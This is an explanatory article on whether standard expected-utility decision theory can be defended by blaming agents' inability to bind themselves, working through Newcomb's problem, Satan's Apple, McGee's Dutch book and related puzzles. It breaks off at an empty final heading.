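# Can standard decision theory be justified by its performance for agents unable to commit?

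## What do standard decision theory, binding and performance mean here?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from her beliefs and values. The standard theory has a single rule, that at each decision she should choose an available act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent who follows this rule can sometimes foresee that it will ruin her. In an example called Satan's Apple, Eve is offered an endless series of apple slices. She knows that each slice is worth eating, but that she will lose her home if she eats them all. She could save herself only by binding herself in advance not to eat them all.

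Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, attribute Eve's ruin to her inability to commit rather than to the decision rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence of the rule fails. Both papers use "binding" in a narrow technical sense, while "standard decision theory" covers at least two theories and "performance" could refer to several different things.

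### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome, and only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone whose favorite holiday destination is Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. A scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would describe her preferences just as well.

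The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing without having studied is worth 5 to her and passing after studying is worth 1, while failing is worth −2 if she had her fun and −8 if she didn't. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utilities are:

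- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. Studying changes her odds of passing, and the calculation has to reflect that. She would be wrong to skip it on the grounds that she will either pass or fail, and would have more fun not studying in either case.

How it should reflect that is a matter of dispute, and Meacham writes the general formula so as to leave room for the dispute:

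EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w), summed over all worlds w

Here *a* is an act, *w* is a world (a complete way things might turn out), and u(w) is its utility. The term cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the weight that *w* gets when the agent considers doing *a*.

Evidential decision theorists fill it with her conditional credence in *w* given *a*, which is her credence that both are true divided by her credence in *a*. This is how confident she would be in *w* if she learned that she was going to do *a*. Causal decision theorists fill it with her credence in *w* "imaged" on *a*. Roughly, this means moving her credence in each world she considers possible to the nearest world in which she does *a*, while holding fixed whatever her act wouldn't influence.

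The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several formulations of the causal theory, of which the philosopher David Lewis's is the easiest to calculate with. To evaluate an act, an agent lists the hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on it, works out how good the act would be under each, and averages the results, weighting each by her unconditional credence in that hypothesis.

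The two theories agree about the student, because studying makes passing more likely by helping to cause it. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not help to cause. Similarly, when a coin's bias is unknown, heads on the first toss is evidence that the second toss will land heads, but has no effect on it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case of such a split, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent's utility is proportional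 to money.

The evidential calculation treats her choice as news about what is in the box:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The causal calculation treats the contents as fixed, because nothing she does now can change them. Let *p* be her credence that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

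So an evidential decision theorist takes one box and a causal decision theorist takes both. People who take one box point out that nearly everyone who does so gets a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument for taking both in terms of a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would earn more. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The agent knows this before she sees any signal, so it is hard to see why she should wait for one. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without agreeing.

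The same textbook shows how the problem can arise without a predictor or a million dollars. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who cares only about her own sentence is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, each gets five years; if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Treating her choice as evidence about her partner's, she expects 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so on the evidential theory she should stay silent. On the causal theory she should confess, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

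"Standard decision theory" here covers both causal and evidential decision theory. Supporters of both agree that an agent should maximise expected utility at each decision, but they disagree about how to calculate it. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, but evidential decision theorists can also use the excuse they offer.

### Binding

Binding here means irrevocably fixing one's own later choices. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released, so that he could hear the Sirens without being lured into danger. He needed to bind himself because he expected the singing to distort what he wanted. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that even an agent who is always perfectly rational and whose values never change can need to do so.

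Meacham sees two natural ways to understand an agent's ability to bind herself. On the first, she has extra acts available, each of which takes her directly to where some plan would have led. On the second, she has no extra acts, only the willpower to carry out whatever she plans.

Willpower doesn't make an agent who obeys standard decision theory better off. If she plans to do what the theory requires at every step, willpower changes nothing, because she would have done those things anyway. If she plans to depart from the theory at some later step, and does so, she no longer obeys it. Since Arntzenius and colleagues claim that agents who obey standard theory do better when they can bind themselves, Meacham concludes that by binding they must mean having the extra acts. He allows that one could describe an iron-willed person as someone whose decision itself takes her straight to the end of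 her plan, but then she has the extra acts.

Adding a step to Newcomb's problem illustrates the extra acts. On Monday, the agent can either accept $50,000 (an invented figure) and go home or enter the game. The predictor studies her that night and fills the boxes. If she entered, on Tuesday she chooses between taking one box and taking both.

This is a decision tree, a branching diagram with a decision at each fork, an arrow for each available act, and an outcome at the end of each path. For Meacham, a decision consists of the agent's credences, her utilities and the acts available to her at that point. A strategy assigns an act to every decision she might face. This tree has four strategies, since each combines entering or declining on Monday with taking one box or two on Tuesday.

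Suppose the agent is a causal decision theorist who cannot bind herself. She knows on Monday that if she enters, she will take both boxes on Tuesday, because the contents will be settled by then. Entering is therefore worth $11,000 to her, so she takes the $50,000 instead. Choosing now in light of what one predicts one will choose later is called sophisticated choice. She has made no mistake by the standards of her own theory, but entering and then taking one box was worth $990,000, because the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and put the million in.

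The *binding closure* of a tree adds, at every fork, one new act for each strategy. Each new act leads directly to the outcome of following that strategy from there. An agent can bind herself, in Meacham's sense, when she is in a tree of this kind. In the example, the agent now has an act on Monday that locks her into entering and taking one box. She will choose it, and the causal theory supports her choice, because on Monday the lock can still influence what the predictor does. On Tuesday the extra acts would come too late to help her. Meacham also allows partial binding, in which she fixes some later choices and leaves the rest open.

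On this definition, whether someone can bind themselves depends on which acts are available to them, so two people with the same beliefs, values and strength of character can differ in this ability. An evidential decision theorist doesn't need the lock in this decision tree because she would take one box on Tuesday anyway, though she faces problems in other cases.

### Intentions, penalties and promises

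An intention that the agent can still revise is not binding. If she resolves on Monday to take one box, she can drop the resolution on Tuesday, and as a causal decision theorist she has a reason to do so, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. She can foresee this on Monday, so making the resolution does not help her.

Forming an intention can sometimes help, though. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must call out "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single call affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he may end up saying "0" forever. They think that if he can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and doing so would make the prize more likely, he is irrational not to form it. The difference seems to be that Fred never has a reason to abandon his intention, whereas the Newcomb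 agent does.

Both notions appear in the literature on commitment. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, discusses a modern Ulysses whose walk home passes a bar full of his friends. On the social theorist Jon Elster's account, as Verbeek describes it, Ulysses commits himself only by removing an option, for instance by taking a different route. Verbeek argues instead that a plan can make going into the bar irrational while leaving it possible. Only Elster's kind of commitment resembles binding. Verbeek's kind goes beyond standard decision theory, because it lets the earlier decision count as a reason later. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, notes that commitment can look either redundant or irrational, a problem close to the one Meacham found with willpower.

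A penalty, unlike binding in the strict sense, leaves the agent a decision to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who signs up for automatic pension deposits that she can't withdraw without a significant charge. She can still spend the money, but now she prefers not to. Similarly, a contract on Monday under which the Newcomb agent forfeits $2,000 for taking both boxes would get her to take one. She would still decide by expected utility on Tuesday. By contrast, Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the bound agent's future self as an automaton that executes the plan. In practice a penalty may work just as well, if one is available and large enough.

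Finally, a credible commitment is one that *other people* have good reason to believe the agent will keep. An agent can bind herself without anyone else finding out, and a good reputation can make her commitment credible even when she isn't bound. Eve needs only to stop herself, whatever others believe about her. The Newcomb agent profits from binding herself only because the predictor can detect it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, imagined a man who faces an armed robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats can no longer get him to open his safe. The drug protects him because the robber can see that it has worked.

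### Performance

Justifying a decision theory by its performance means arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. The claim could be about single acts, whole sequences of acts, or standing dispositions to choose in a certain way, and participants in the debate disagree about which of these matters.

Causal decision theory does well in Newcomb's problem if performance is measured one act at a time. Whatever is in the opaque box, an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking only the opaque one. One-boxers are richer, but people who measure performance this way don't count that against the theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy but did not get rich by flying business class.

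Scoring whole sequences of choices gives a different result. The causal decision theorist who went home on Monday with $50,000 passed up a course of action worth $940,000 more, though none of her choices was irrational by her theory. Arntzenius and colleagues do not count this as a failure of rationality. They argue that an agent faces particular decisions at particular times, and that a norm that applied only to the whole sequence could not motivate her at any of them. They conclude that she is not irrational if each of her choices is rational. Much of their defence of standard theory rests on this substantial claim, which someone who thinks that a plan can itself be rational or irrational has no reason to accept.

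Dispositions matter because other agents can respond to them, as the predictor does. A causal decision theorist can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way of reconciling the two camps. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, arguing that a rational act is one that results from the way of deliberating that serves the agent best overall. If they are right, an agent who did well to plan on one-boxing can rationally take one box on Tuesday even if no lock binds her.

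## How can a series of sound choices end in disaster?

In Satan's Apple, Eve loses her home through a series of choices that each leave her better off. In Meacham's numerical version, Satan halves an apple, then halves what remains, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so that by the end of two minutes he has offered her every piece. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and piece number *n* 1/2ⁿ. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10. If she accepts only finitely many, there is no penalty.

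When the first piece arrives, Eve can reason as follows. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose the Garden whatever she does now, and accepting this piece at least adds 1/2. If she is going to accept only finitely many of the others, one more still leaves the number finite, so accepting adds 1/2 and costs nothing. Either way she is better off by 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. Here are three ways the two minutes could go:

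- She declines everything: 0
- She accepts the first 100 pieces and then stops: 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost 1
- She accepts everything: 1 − 10 = −9

No single piece causes the penalty. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, refusing just one of them would still leave her with infinitely many, so it would not save her.

### Deciding all at once

Arntzenius and colleagues separate two versions of the puzzle. In one, Eve decides once, by handing Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Satan can argue that her list should include piece 1, because adding it would improve any list that lacks it, and that the same is true of every other piece.

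This would be a good argument if there were finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit, and her green trousers go better than her other trousers with anything else she might wear. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. Any best outfit must include the green trousers, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve it.

Eve has no best list, because adding a piece improves any finite list, and she loses the Garden if she follows an infinite one. Every list that keeps her in the Garden could therefore be improved, so the fact that adding piece 1 would improve a list is no reason to rule it out.

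She can still choose well. The finite lists get as close as she likes to a value of 1, so Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she take some very large finite number of pieces. Meacham allows an agent with no best act to choose any act whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit. With a margin of one billionth, the first 30 pieces would be enough.

### Deciding one piece at a time

When the pieces arrive in sequence, Eve can choose only whether to accept the piece in front of her. If she could bind herself, she could commit at the start to taking just the first million pieces, and would be in as good a position as if she could choose a whole list at once. If she can't, Satan's argument also needs the premise that she is sure her present choice will not influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues call this the "no influence" case, and they accept that rationality then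 requires her to take every piece.

Without the premise, refusing can be the right choice. Suppose Eve is confident that accepting piece 1 would cause her to accept all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Accepting then gets her −9 and refusing gets her 0, so she should refuse.

The influence would have to be extremely reliable, however, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out. If Eve refused piece 1 but still had a one in ten million chance of accepting each of the infinitely many later pieces, independently of the others, she would accept infinitely many of them with probability 1. Binding would fail in the same way if she still had even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at every offer.

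Resolving to stop after a million pieces does not help Eve either. At the next piece, she would have as much reason to drop her resolution as the Newcomb agent has to drop theirs on Tuesday.

Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, to make it easier to accept that she must take every piece. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he serves her best by accepting piece 37. The others reason the same way, so together they accept every piece and Eve loses the Garden.

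The more a person's later selves resemble strangers in other cubicles, the more persuasive this comparison is. People's choices normally affect what they do later, through habit, memory and resolve, so an agent who satisfies the no-influence assumption is unusual. But such an agent is possible, and standard decision theory applies to her as much as to anyone else.

For an evidential decision theorist, the assumption has to be stronger. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs, and on the evidential theory that is a reason to refuse. Meacham therefore specifies that if Eve follows the evidential theory, she does not regard any of her choices as evidence about the others. That is hard to believe of someone who knows she will reason the same way each time.

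### Donald's mistake

Two related puzzles are easier to solve. In Trumped, God offers Donald two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Otherwise he will stay in Purgatory forever. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

In Rouble Trouble, Donald pays a bank a million dollars to receive an infinite series of offers between 12:00 and 1:00. Each time, the bank gives him ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. His pile grows by nine roubles with each offer, yet at 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble at a later one.

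The puzzle goes back to Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, which uses dollar bills. Each time, the agent can either take one bill, or take a larger bundle and give up his lowest-numbered bill to be destroyed. If he always chooses the larger profit, he ends up worse off than if he had always chosen the smaller one.

Arntzenius and colleagues think that Donald goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The first ten roubles look like a gain of nine. But if he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he accepts this one. In Trumped, he would also need to know what happens if he declines, such as whether God will make another offer, and the story leaves this open.

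Eve does not make Donald's mistake. She considers everything she might do later and finds that accepting is better in every case, because she gets to eat whatever she takes. Ten more roubles are worth nothing to Donald if he is going to burn them all, whereas another piece of apple is worth something to Eve even if she is about to lose the Garden.

### Bets with ever larger stakes

In another of the puzzles, chance is involved. It comes from the philosopher Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent is willing to accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, a man on the street in St Petersburg tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers Bill an infinite series of bets on when that will happen. These are the first three:

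| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if it first lands tails on toss 1 | 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it first lands tails on toss 1 | $9 if it first lands tails on toss 2 | 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it first lands tails on toss 2 | $21 if it first lands tails on toss 3 | 1/8 × $21 − 1/4 × $10 = $0.125 |

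In all other cases the bets are void. The possible loss on bet 1 does not reduce its expected value, because the probability that the coin never lands tails is 0. With each further bet, the stakes slightly more than double and the expected value halves but stays positive. If Bill values money in proportion to its amount, every bet is worth accepting.

If he accepts them all, he is certain to lose $1. If the coin first lands tails on toss 1, he wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it first lands tails on toss 2, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. If it first lands tails on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. The pattern continues forever, and if the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on bet 1.

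Favourable bets can add up to a certain loss. If Bill accepts only the first ten, he loses $1 if the coin first lands tails on any of the first nine tosses (probability 511/512), wins $3,069 if it first lands tails on the tenth (probability 1/1,024), and otherwise breaks even. The ten bets together have an expected value of just under $2. Each further bet makes the winning outcome rarer and the prize larger, and brings the combined expected value closer to $2. But if he accepts all of the bets, no winning outcome remains.

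Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* makes the general point that the expected value of an infinite collection of bets need not equal the limit of the expected values of its finite parts. The two can differ here because there is no fixed maximum on how much Bill can win or lose along the way.

If Bill has to decide about all the bets at once, he is in the same position as Eve with her list. He does well to accept a large finite number of bets, but there is no best number. If the bets come one at a time and he can't influence his later choices, his reason for accepting each bet is the same as Eve's reason for accepting each piece.

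### Two tickets

An agent can also get into this kind of trouble with only two choices. In a game that Arntzenius and colleagues describe, a lottery has already fixed the values of two tickets, A and B. Each is worth $1, $2, $4, $8 or some higher power of two, with no upper limit, and one is always worth twice as much as the other. If either ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. If either is worth any larger amount, the other is worth double that amount with probability 3/7 and half with probability 4/7.

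In round one, the agent learns that A is worth $4. She can stick, or she can pay one cent to have the value of B minus the value of A added to her bank account. She expects B to be worth 3/7 × $8 + 4/7 × $2 = $32/7, or about $4.57, so she pays.

The organisers then erase her memory of A's value, though not of what she chose, and tell her that B is worth, say, $8. Now she can stick, or pay one cent to have the value of A minus the value of B added to her account. She expects A to be worth 3/7 × $16 + 4/7 × $4 = $64/7, or about $9.14, so she pays again. The two transfers cancel out, so she has lost two cents. The same would have happened with any other values, and she would have broken even by sticking both times.

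Sophisticated choice doesn't prevent the loss. In round one she can predict that she will pay in round two. She expects to lose about 58 cents if she sticks now and pays then, but only two cents if she pays both times, so she pays both times. The organisers could also charge more, since she would pay any fee below about 28 cents in each round, and they could run the game repeatedly. If she could commit before the game started, she would commit to sticking in both rounds.

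The trick works on one person only if she forgets A's value. If she remembered that A was worth $4 and then learned that B was worth $8, she would know that switching back would cost her $4. But the trick can work on two people who forget nothing. Suppose two friends agree to share their winnings and go into separate rooms, where one learns the value of A and the other the value of B. Each has reason to pay, and together they lose two cents, because their decisions rest on different information.

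*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a case involving only one person, who forgets nothing. Lin has a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total has no limit. Lin's utility is proportional to money, and she prefers a ticket whose result she doesn't know to any finite sum.

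Someone with a separate ticket for the same kind of gamble will meet her unless she pays $50 to avoid it. At the meeting he will tell her how much her ticket has won, then offer to swap tickets if she pays him $100. Her winnings will be finite, so she will want to swap. But before she knows the result, she regards the two tickets as equally good and would hate to pay $100 to exchange them. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Yet she would have been $50 better off, whatever the coins did, if she had gone to the meeting and kept her ticket.

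### What the cases depend on

The cases differ in which of three unusual ingredients they need.

| Case | Infinitely many choices | Unbounded utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | Yes | No | No |
| Rouble Trouble | Yes | No | No |
| McGee's bets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-ticket game | No | Yes | Yes, or a second person |
| Lin's ticket | No | Yes | No |

Rouble Trouble works even if Donald's utility is bounded, because he only needs to prefer more roubles to fewer. Each extra rouble could be worth less to him than the one before, like the pieces of Eve's apple.

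The two-ticket game does require it. Suppose, for illustration, that no ticket could be worth more than $1,024 and that the organisers scaled up the remaining probabilities to add to 1. An agent who learned that A was worth $1,024 would know that B was worth only $512, so she would keep A. She would still lose two cents most of the time, but her choices would no longer guarantee a loss. They would amount to a good gamble, with a few per cent chance of winning hundreds of dollars.

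Russell and Isaacs find two arguments in Arntzenius and colleagues' defence of agents like these. The first is that an agent can't be blamed for choosing an option that is worse than another if every option she has is worse than another. That applies to Eve when she fills in her list, but not to Lin, who had a strategy that no other strategy was sure to beat. The second is that an agent is not at fault if each of her choices is rational and she can't control her later self. This applies to Lin, but it has nothing in particular to do with infinity.

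Russell and Isaacs themselves blame Lin's preferences. They argue for a Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies even to questions with infinitely many possible answers, provided the answers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If an agent would prefer one option to another whichever answer she learned, she should prefer it before she learns the answer. Lin would prefer the other ticket whatever her own had won, and her own ticket whatever the other had won, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. On this view, her loss is a symptom of a flaw in her preferences, and the flaw would remain even if she could prevent the loss by binding herself.

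### A discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, diagnose the problem in Satan's Apple and several similar puzzles as a discontinuity at infinity. Accepting the first one, two or three pieces is worth 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8 to Eve, and the value approaches 1 as the number of pieces grows. These choices approach accepting every piece, which is worth −9. In cases like this, a series of improvements leads towards a choice that is much worse than the improvements would suggest.

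They compare this to having circular preferences, as when someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Eve's preferences contain no finite circle, but an infinite series of steps, each of which she regards as an improvement, can take her from one choice to another that she likes less. This makes her vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together are certain to leave her worse off, even though her preferences have no obvious flaw.

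They examine two main kinds of solution, one of which is binding. They point out that any norm forbidding Eve to take all the pieces has to be restricted to agents who can bind themselves, so it wouldn't help an Eve who can't.

The other appeals to how an agent's expectations about her own choices change as she deliberates. Here they use a simpler version of the story, in which Eve loses the Garden only if she accepts every piece, and the offers end if she refuses one. She starts with some credence that she will accept each piece if it is offered. She works out which choice looks better given those credences, becomes more confident that she will make that choice, and repeats the process.

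If Eve is sure that she will stop somewhere, it looks safe to accept the next piece, so she becomes more confident that she will accept it. But if she becomes confident enough of accepting piece after piece, she will expect to accept them all, and refusing will start to look better. Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that this process can settle only when her credence that she will accept each piece is 0 or 1. Any pattern of 0s and 1s is stable, because their updating rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1. Eve could be certain that she will take nothing, or exactly 100 pieces, or all of them, and further deliberation would not change her mind. So this kind of deliberation does not by itself lead her to a sensible place to stop.

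They conclude that if these solutions fail, the examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid, since an agent could be open to a money pump without being irrational.

*A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) presents a different problem with infinitely many choices, in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them, even though the choices are independent. Eve, by contrast, can choose rationally every time, but she loses the Garden by doing so.

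### Should utilities be bounded?

A common reply to puzzles like McGee's is that a rational agent's utilities must be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for her. McGee himself drew this conclusion. With such a limit, the prizes in his bets can't keep growing in value, so the bets eventually stop being worth accepting. A limit also prevents the certain loss in the two-ticket game, and it means that Lin would prefer a large enough sum of money to an unplayed ticket.

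Arntzenius and colleagues object that some people with unbounded utilities seem perfectly coherent. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance *p* of extending his life, however small, if the extension were long enough. He must then value those extra years more than 1/*p* times as much as a dollar. Since *p* can be as small as one likes, there can be no limit to how much he values extra years.

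Yudkowsky's blog post *Trust in Bayes* also rejects the reply. He argues that an agent with bounded utilities would at some point prefer a 50% chance of an enormous amount of fun to a 49.99% chance of an incomparably larger amount, which he finds absurd. Russell and Isaacs think intuitions about huge rewards are unreliable, but they argue that bounding utilities rules out more than it needs to. Someone who values a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park could still avoid Lin's problem, even though no bounded scale of ordinary numbers could represent her preferences.

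Even if utilities must be bounded, several of the cases remain. Satan's Apple is one, because Eve's utilities never go below −10 or above 1. In another, from Yudkowsky, someone offers an agent $0.50 today, then offers to replace it with $0.75 tomorrow, $0.875 the day after, and so on. The amount never reaches $1, but an agent who accepts every offer never gets any money.

In the comments on the post, Neel Krishnaswami defends McGee. He says that with bounded utilities, the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their expected values, so an agent who judges each bet by its expected value gets the right result. This is a good answer to McGee's bets, but it does not help with Satan's Apple, where Eve can be certain what every combination of pieces is worth and the difficulty comes from having to make infinitely many choices.

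The problem in Rouble Trouble also remains if Donald always prefers more roubles to fewer, and the problem in Trumped remains if each further deal is still attractive to him. Arntzenius and colleagues add two betting cases with small stakes. In one, God has chosen a planet from an infinite numbered collection, and the angel Gabriel thinks each planet had the same infinitesimal chance of being chosen. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On planet *n*, Gabriel loses $2 if God chose it and wins $1/2ⁿ if not. He likes each bet, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others. One could reply that Gabriel's credences are defective, because the probabilities of the individual planets do not add up to 1 in the usual way.

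That reply does not apply to Gretel, who makes only two bets. A dart has landed somewhere on a board, and her credence that it is in a certain region is 1/3. She can first bet that it is outside the region, winning $2 if she is right and losing $3 if she is wrong. The expected value of this bet is 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about $0.33. The organisers have divided the board into infinitely many parts, and after the first bet they will tell her which part the dart is in. Whichever part they name, her credence that the dart is in the region will rise to 2/3. She will then be willing to bet on the region at the same stakes, again with an expected value of about $0.33. She is certain to win one bet and lose the other, so she will lose $1 overall.

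Gretel can foresee this, but that gives her no reason to refuse the first bet, because by her present credences she expects to lose $1.33 if she makes only the second. She could protect herself by committing in advance to refuse the second bet.

Her credences could not behave like this if the board had finitely many parts, each with some chance of containing the dart, because her present credence would then have to be an average of the credences she might have later. The case depends on her having credence 0 that the dart is in any particular part, but still having definite views about what to believe if it is there. One could deny that rational agents have such views. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that anyone who does so must explain how Gretel should change her mind when she learns something to which she had given credence 0, and they doubt that this will be easy.

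Bounding utilities also makes no difference to the causal decision theorist who takes $50,000 on Monday because she knows she would take both of Newcomb's boxes on Tuesday. She has only two decisions to make, at most $1,001,000 is at stake, and she forgets nothing.

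## Is the theory at fault, or the inability to bind?

Eve, Gretel and the players of the two-ticket game could all have avoided their losses by fixing their later choices in advance or by following a different decision rule. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that rational people lose in situations like these only because they cannot bind themselves, and that the losses do not show anything wrong with how they choose.

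### The defence step by step

With Eve as the example, their argument goes like this:

1. Eve never decides about the whole apple at once, only about one piece at a time.
2. There are no standards of rationality for a series of choices beyond the standards for the choices in it.
3. If Eve is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, taking the piece in front of her has a higher expected utility than refusing it.
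4. A plan that she can still revise, such as stopping after a million pieces, doesn't change this, because taking piece 1,000,001 still has the higher expected utility.
5. So each of her choices is rational, and there is nothing further for her to be irrational about.
6. If she could have bound herself, she would have kept the Garden. She lost it because she lacked an ability, and lacking that ability is not irrational.

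The claim about series of choices rules out the tempting compromise that each of Eve's choices was rational but the pattern was irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a standard for the whole pattern could not motivate her. They also think it is bad method to respond to a puzzle by adding special constraints to the concept of rationality when the ordinary account of choice is intuitively compelling and reasonably well understood.

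One can accept all of this and still deny that Eve should take piece 1,000,001. The rule "do now whatever a good plan made at the start would have you do now" mentions a plan but applies to individual choices. When piece 1,000,001 arrives, the rule requires her to refuse it, and can motivate her then as well as the rule of maximising expected utility can. Meacham makes a similar point about the rules he constructs, which prescribe an act in each decision without requiring willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment. One of them is even compatible with time-slice rationality, the view that what an agent should do depends only on her state of mind at the time.

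So the argument depends mostly on the claim that taking each piece is rational because it has the highest expected utility. This is somewhat plausible on its own, since Eve ends up with more apple if she takes the piece, whatever she does later. But standard decision theory requires the same thing, so someone who sees Eve's ruin as evidence against the theory won't accept the claim without a separate reason to disregard the ruin.

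### The advisers and Fred

The story of the advisers in separate cubicles partly provides such a reason. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest imagining that every adviser except number 37 has already chosen. Whether Eve will keep the Garden is by then settled, so it is hard to fault him for accepting his piece. The same is true of each of the others. If none of them is at fault, the natural conclusion is that their situation is to blame, because it leaves them no rational way to coordinate.

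However, even if no adviser is at fault, the rule they follow may be. Suppose they all went to the same school, which could have taught them either to maximise expected utility or to accept a piece only if its number is a million or lower. Eve loses the Garden if they learned the first rule, but with the second she keeps it and gets nearly all of the apple. No adviser is responsible for what the others do, but it still makes sense to ask which rule the school should have taught. A defender of standard theory can answer that the most useful rule to teach need not be the correct account of rational choice. That may be right, but the story of the cubicles doesn't establish it.

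Eve also differs from the advisers because she makes every choice herself, whereas no single adviser brings about the disaster. Arntzenius and colleagues think this doesn't matter if she has no more influence over her later choices than one adviser has over another. Someone who thinks that being one person over time involves a responsibility to one's own plans will disagree.

Fred's case also tests the claim about series of choices. He says "0" every time and misses the prize, although he had nothing to lose by saying "1". Arntzenius and colleagues look for a single decision to blame, although it is especially tempting here to say that the series was irrational even though no single call was. They acknowledge that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker has analyzed an example from game theory in that way. In their view, if Fred could have formed a helpful intention at the start, his mistake was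 failing to form it. If he couldn't, or if he formed it but was unlucky and said "0" every time anyway, none of his decisions was irrational.

This is consistent, but Fred is easier to help than Eve. He is indifferent at every call, so he could adopt a policy of breaking ties by saying "1", and each of his choices would still maximise expected utility. No such policy could help Eve, because she is never indifferent. To keep the Garden without binding herself or influencing her later choices, she must at some point refuse a piece that standard theory requires her to take.

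### How reliable does binding have to be?

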